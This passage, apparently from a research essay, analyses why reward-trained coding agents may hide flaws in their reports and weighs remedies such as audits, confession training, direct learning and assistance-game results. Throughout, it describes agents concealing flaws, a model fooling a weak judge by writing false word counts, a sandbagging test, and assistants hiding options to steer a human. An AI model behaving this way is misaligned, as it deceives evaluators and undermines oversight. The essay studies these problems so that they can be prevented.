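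In a long-term relationship, the agent itself could lose by hiding a flaw. Suppose the evaluator trusts the agent completely until she discovers a hidden flaw, and from then on holds u = 0.3. The agent gains 0.4 from the hidden flaw, but after the discovery its average score drops from 0.88 to at most 0.76. If she is certain to find out straight away, the lost trust outweighs the gain after four more programs. If she has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected loss outweighs the gain after 34.

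Reputation can give an agent a reason to disclose flaws only if the training signal for a report includes scores the agent gets much later. Decoupled approval and MONA don't use later scores to train earlier actions, so they also remove the agent's reason to protect its reputation.

The evaluator also has to know a lot about the agent. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, she can form calibrated beliefs about the world if she knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, even if the agent interferes with what she sees. If the agent changes its policy between rounds, she needs to know its starting policy and the rule for updating it. A calibrated prior over possible policies would also be enough. People who rate a language model's work during training have neither this knowledge nor such a prior.

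### Proving that good work is good

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that when sellers know more than their customers, their silence may reveal that their goods are poor. The argument assumes that sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, and that they may keep quiet but can't lie.

Suppose goods come in five equally common grades, worth 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If every seller stays silent, buyers will pay the average, 0.6. Sellers of the top two grades can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The remaining silent goods are now worth 0.4 on average, which gives sellers of the 0.6 grade a reason to prove their quality too. That lowers the average to 0.3, and sellers of the 0.4 grade follow. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, ends when only sellers of the worst grade are silent and buyers know that silence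 means the worst grade.

In the running example, agents with flawless programs have to speak first. If each could supply a proof of correctness, the evaluator would know that a program with neither a proof nor a reported flaw has a hidden flaw. Her u for such programs would be 1 and silence would score 0.2, so an agent with a flawed program would disclose the flaw and score 0.6.

An agent can't start this process just by saying its program is sound, since it could say the same of a flawed one. It needs evidence that it couldn't produce if the program were flawed, such as a formal proof or tests that the evaluator chose and ran herself.

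Ronald Dye found an exception in 1985. If buyers think that a seller may have nothing to disclose, silence has an innocent explanation, so sellers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it. A coding agent's silence may also be innocent, either because the agent didn't notice the flaw or because its program is flawless but can't be proved so.

The second excuse is easy to put into numbers. Let k be the share of flawless programs that come with a proof, and suppose the agent hides every flaw. Among the programs with neither a proof nor a reported flaw, the share with a hidden flaw is

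0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − k)).

Disclosure is better than silence once this is above 0.5, which requires k to be above 4/7, or about 57%. If a smaller share of flawless programs come with proofs, flawed programs can still be mistaken for flawless ones that lack proofs.

Proofs also take effort, and the agent has little reason to write one when the evaluator is trusting. At u = 0.1, proving a flawless program sound raises the agent's score from 0.92 to 1, so the agent will skip the proof if the effort lowers its payoff by more than 0.08. At u = 0.3, that limit rises to 0.24.

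People turn out to be more trusting than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested it with a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback.

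The senders withheld information because they correctly expected that to work. This is bad news for anyone training an agent, since reinforcement learning gives the agent many more chances to learn the same thing. The condition about feedback is more hopeful, but an evaluator gets no useful feedback on silence unless somebody later tells her which of the silent programs had flaws. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means, and an evaluator could use the same help.

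### Audits

An audit can supply that feedback and also change the agent's incentives directly. Suppose an inspector finds the flaw in a silently flawed program with probability a, and the program then scores f. Otherwise it gets the usual score for a program with no reported flaw, which is s = 1 − 0.8u. Silence stops paying when

a > (s − 0.6) / (s − f).

If a discovered flaw scores 0 and u is 0.1, the threshold is 0.32/0.92, or about 35%. It falls as the evaluator becomes more suspicious and as the penalty becomes harsher:

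| Score for a discovered flaw | u = 0 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (what the program is worth) | 50% | 44% | 29% |
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 21% |
| −1 | 20% | 17% | 9% |

Unlike suspicion or a bonus for admissions, audits don't make flawed work more attractive than good work. An agent with a flawless program still gets 0.92, provided the inspector doesn't raise false alarms.

The thresholds refer to the chance of finding a flaw, not the chance of an inspection. An inspector who finds only half the flaws has to inspect about 70% of the programs with no reported flaw to reach 35%. If inspections make the agent honest, the evaluator is right to trust it more, and her u falls to 0. That raises the threshold to 40%, so the designers can't relax the inspections once they have worked.

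An honest agent reports no flaw in 70% of its programs, so auditing 40% of those takes 0.28 audits per program. Honesty raises the average value of a program by 0.12. If the inspector never misses a flaw, the audits are worth their cost as long as each one costs less than about 0.43, a bit less than half the value of a flawless program. Checking a large codebase thoroughly could easily cost more.

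In theory, harsher penalties allow fewer inspections. With a 1% chance of discovery at u = 0.1, a discovered flaw would have to score below about −31. The reward for silence would then have a standard deviation of about 3.2, ten times the difference of 0.32 that training is supposed to correct, so the agent would need a great many trials to learn from it. The agent would also receive the full penalty for flaws it had missed, unless the inspector could tell ignorance from concealment.

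Lang and colleagues mention a related option: mixing a few evaluations based on full evidence with many that use partial evidence and take fewer resources. In the terms of the 2017 paper on corrupt rewards, each full evaluation is a safe state. The mix also improves the agent's incentives, because the agent doesn't know beforehand which programs will get a full evaluation.

### Training models to confess

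The evaluator could ask the agent about the flaw and reward a truthful answer, instead of looking for the flaw herself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model gives its main answer, a system message asks for a second output, the *confession*. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

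A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the main answer, so an agent that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the second reward, even after it has cheated to earn the first. They imagine a hard programming task on which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance. A model that maximises reward will choose the hack, but in its confession it can show exactly how it fooled the tests. If the judge would accept that evidence more than half the time and a false denial half the time, confessing earns more reward on average. Verifying one specific admission is also easier for a judge than searching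 an answer for everything that might be wrong with it.

The running example shows why this might work where the ordinary score fails. Suppose the judge scores a confession by how likely she thinks it is to be accurate. At u = 0.1, she gives "no flaws" a score of 0.9. If the agent points out the flaw and shows that it is real, she gives the admission 1. Disclosure scores 0.1 higher, and it would score higher at any u above 0, whereas the ordinary score favours disclosure only when u is above 0.5. The two scores differ because admitting a flaw makes the program look worse without making the admission less accurate.

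The calculation also shows why the two rewards must be kept separate. If the judge's score for the confession counted towards the main answer, a model could gain 0.1 by writing a flawed program on purpose and then admitting it. And if the evaluator read the confession before she scored the program, admitting the flaw would reduce the agent's reward by 0.32.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of violations it failed to confess was higher, because not every answer broke an instruction. If half of them had, for example, it would have failed to confess almost 9% of the violations. Most of the failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake, so they don't count as silence about a known flaw.

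The most relevant experiment used a deliberately weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became less accurate about whether the answers met the requirements, but the confessions became more honest. Eventually the model admitted nearly every failure, although the judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool.

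This is good evidence that an uninformed judge can train an honest confession, but even a poor judge can check a miscounted sentence once the model points it out. An agent may know that its program has a subtle security flaw but be unable to demonstrate it convincingly. If the judge then scores its admission below the 0.9 she gives to "no flaws", the agent again does better by hiding the flaw.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to say so plainly instead of saying that it wasn't sure. The apparent exception was a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model does badly on purpose, here because it has read that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. Most of the supposed failures were borderline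 cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but stayed silent about why.

They also point out that a model might answer questions honestly but not mention problems nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal such problems, because the model writes it to solve the task rather than to answer set questions. In many of their tests, a monitor that saw the confession did worse than one that saw the reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. Several of those tests measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model, which isn't really something to confess. But confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning.

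Confession training doesn't make the main report more honest, and it isn't meant to. The silently flawed program still scores 0.92, so the agent has a reason to leave the flaw out of its report. This may matter less if someone reads the confession before using the program. If the agent hides every flaw in its report but confesses to 90% of them, and people repair those, the average program is worth 0.868. That recovers nine tenths of the 0.12 that would be lost if the agent stayed silent. Some models will confess without special training, as Claude Opus 4.5 typically did for the researcher at Redwood Research.

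However, the designers must not let the confession feed back into the reward. They may be tempted to use confessions to find bad answers and mark them down in the next round of training, but an agent trained that way would again lose reward by being honest.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little computation and data. Because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, Barak and colleagues hope to add confessions to all the environments where models ordinarily train, not just to special honesty tests.

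### Agents that aim at the true reward

All these remedies try to improve the score the agent pursues. In *direct learning*, which Everitt and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper, the agent instead pursues the intended reward function itself. It doesn't know what that function is, so it treats the user's feedback as evidence, and a high score is useful only for what it reveals about that function.

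Everitt and colleagues assume, much as they did for reward functions, that the feedback is private and uninformative about what happens next, and that rewards don't depend on it. Feedback can then affect the agent's reward only by changing what the agent does. They conclude that the agent's only possible motive for influencing the feedback is to make it more informative about what the user wants. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that knows it can trust the user goes to her as soon as possible.

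Such an agent has two reasons to disclose a flaw. If it believes that people prefer repaired programs to broken ones, it values disclosure at 0.6 and silence at 0.2, whatever the evaluator would say. If it is unsure what the evaluator wants, it learns more from her opinion when she knows about the flaw than when she wrongly thinks the program is sound.

The agent's choice now depends on its *likelihood function*, which states how probable each piece of feedback is for each thing the user might want. The designers have to specify this function, because the agent never observes the true rewards and so can't learn it from experience. Suppose they assume that the evaluator sees everything and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent starts out 99% sure that a program with a hidden flaw is worth 0.2, with a 1% chance that it is worth 0.9. It then submits one such program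 and receives a score of 0.92. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the correct value falls from 99% to about 13%. It now expects silence to be worth about 0.81 and disclosure 0.6, so it hides flaws even though it is trying to give the user what she wants.

If the likelihood function modelled her as judging only by the report, the agent would learn almost nothing about hidden flaws from the same 0.92, and it would go on disclosing them. Choosing the right likelihood function is the same problem as modelling her beliefs in Lang and colleagues' version of RLHF. Everitt and colleagues add that a common choice, which treats the user as acting more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, doesn't fit feedback the agent has tampered with. An agent with the wrong likelihood function may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

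The motive to gather information can cause harm, since an agent might forcibly interrogate the user to learn her preferences. This seems far-fetched for an agent that writes software, but a milder version would be to keep interrupting her with questions.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss an agent that needs no such likelihood function. It asks what reward function would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and then optimises that function. This prevents the agent from influencing what it is taught, but it can fail badly when flaws are hidden. If the safe policy always discloses flaws, the evaluator would have been right to trust every report that mentioned none, and a reward function based on her view of the reports would give those programs 1. The agent can then hide a flaw and collect 1 instead of 0.6, because the reward function treats its reports as if the safe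 policy had written them.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

An agent that shares its user's goals will still sometimes withhold information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies a game in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Each sees only part of the world. The assistant's action counts as interference if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the immediate reward but given the human more information.

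In one of the paper's examples, the assistant reveals bad news without any special incentive to do so. The assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. If she can't tell whether the installation worked, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which gives 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs it only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, because its reward depends on what happens to her rather than on her opinion of the assistant.

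The paper proves that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, but one with private information may have to. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. The assistant can communicate only by removing versions from the list. Every optimal solution to this game involves interference, because the assistant does best by removing every incompatible version. If one of four available versions is compatible, a human who picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and always with the shortened one.

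That is consistent with the standard result in decision theory that more information never hurts someone who uses it well, if we consider the assistant's whole policy. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shortened list which ones are compatible, and she couldn't have learned that from the full list. The paper proves that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't reduce what she can learn.

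None of this excuses an agent that hides a flaw in its program. The assistant in the CUDA example interferes because it can't talk. The paper also proves that an assistant never needs to take an interfering action if it can communicate with the human without limit or penalty, and an agent that writes a report can do so, or nearly so. In the running example, the agent could raise the program's value from 0.2 to 0.6 by mentioning the flaw.

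With real channels, though, reading takes time and people misunderstand what they read. The paper includes a case in which less information leads to better decisions. A human chooses between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which only identifies the better setting. She chooses noisily, by the same kind of formula as Lang and colleagues' evaluator, and makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With β = 1, she averages about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. She does worse with the manual because, when the better setting is worth only 1, it shows her that the choice hardly matters and she becomes careless.

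The assistant may also interfere to learn what she likes. In another example, she chooses between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one look like a machine with graphics processors. Her choice reveals which type she prefers, and the assistant can use this when it later chooses for her. It doesn't need this trick if she can tell it her preferences directly.

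In simulations with five products, the assistant knew one fact about some of them and the human knew another fact about each. The assistant could hide products from her to steer her towards the rest. When it had no private information, every product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products were worth hiding, up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what she knew about it. When she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice for her.

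An ideal agent would therefore leave flaws out of its reports when they aren't worth the reader's attention. It would still report the flaw in the running example, unless she would lose more than 0.4 by reading about it. It might well omit a misspelt comment in the code. If she knows that the agent omits only trivial flaws, she can correctly take its silence as a sign that nothing serious is wrong.
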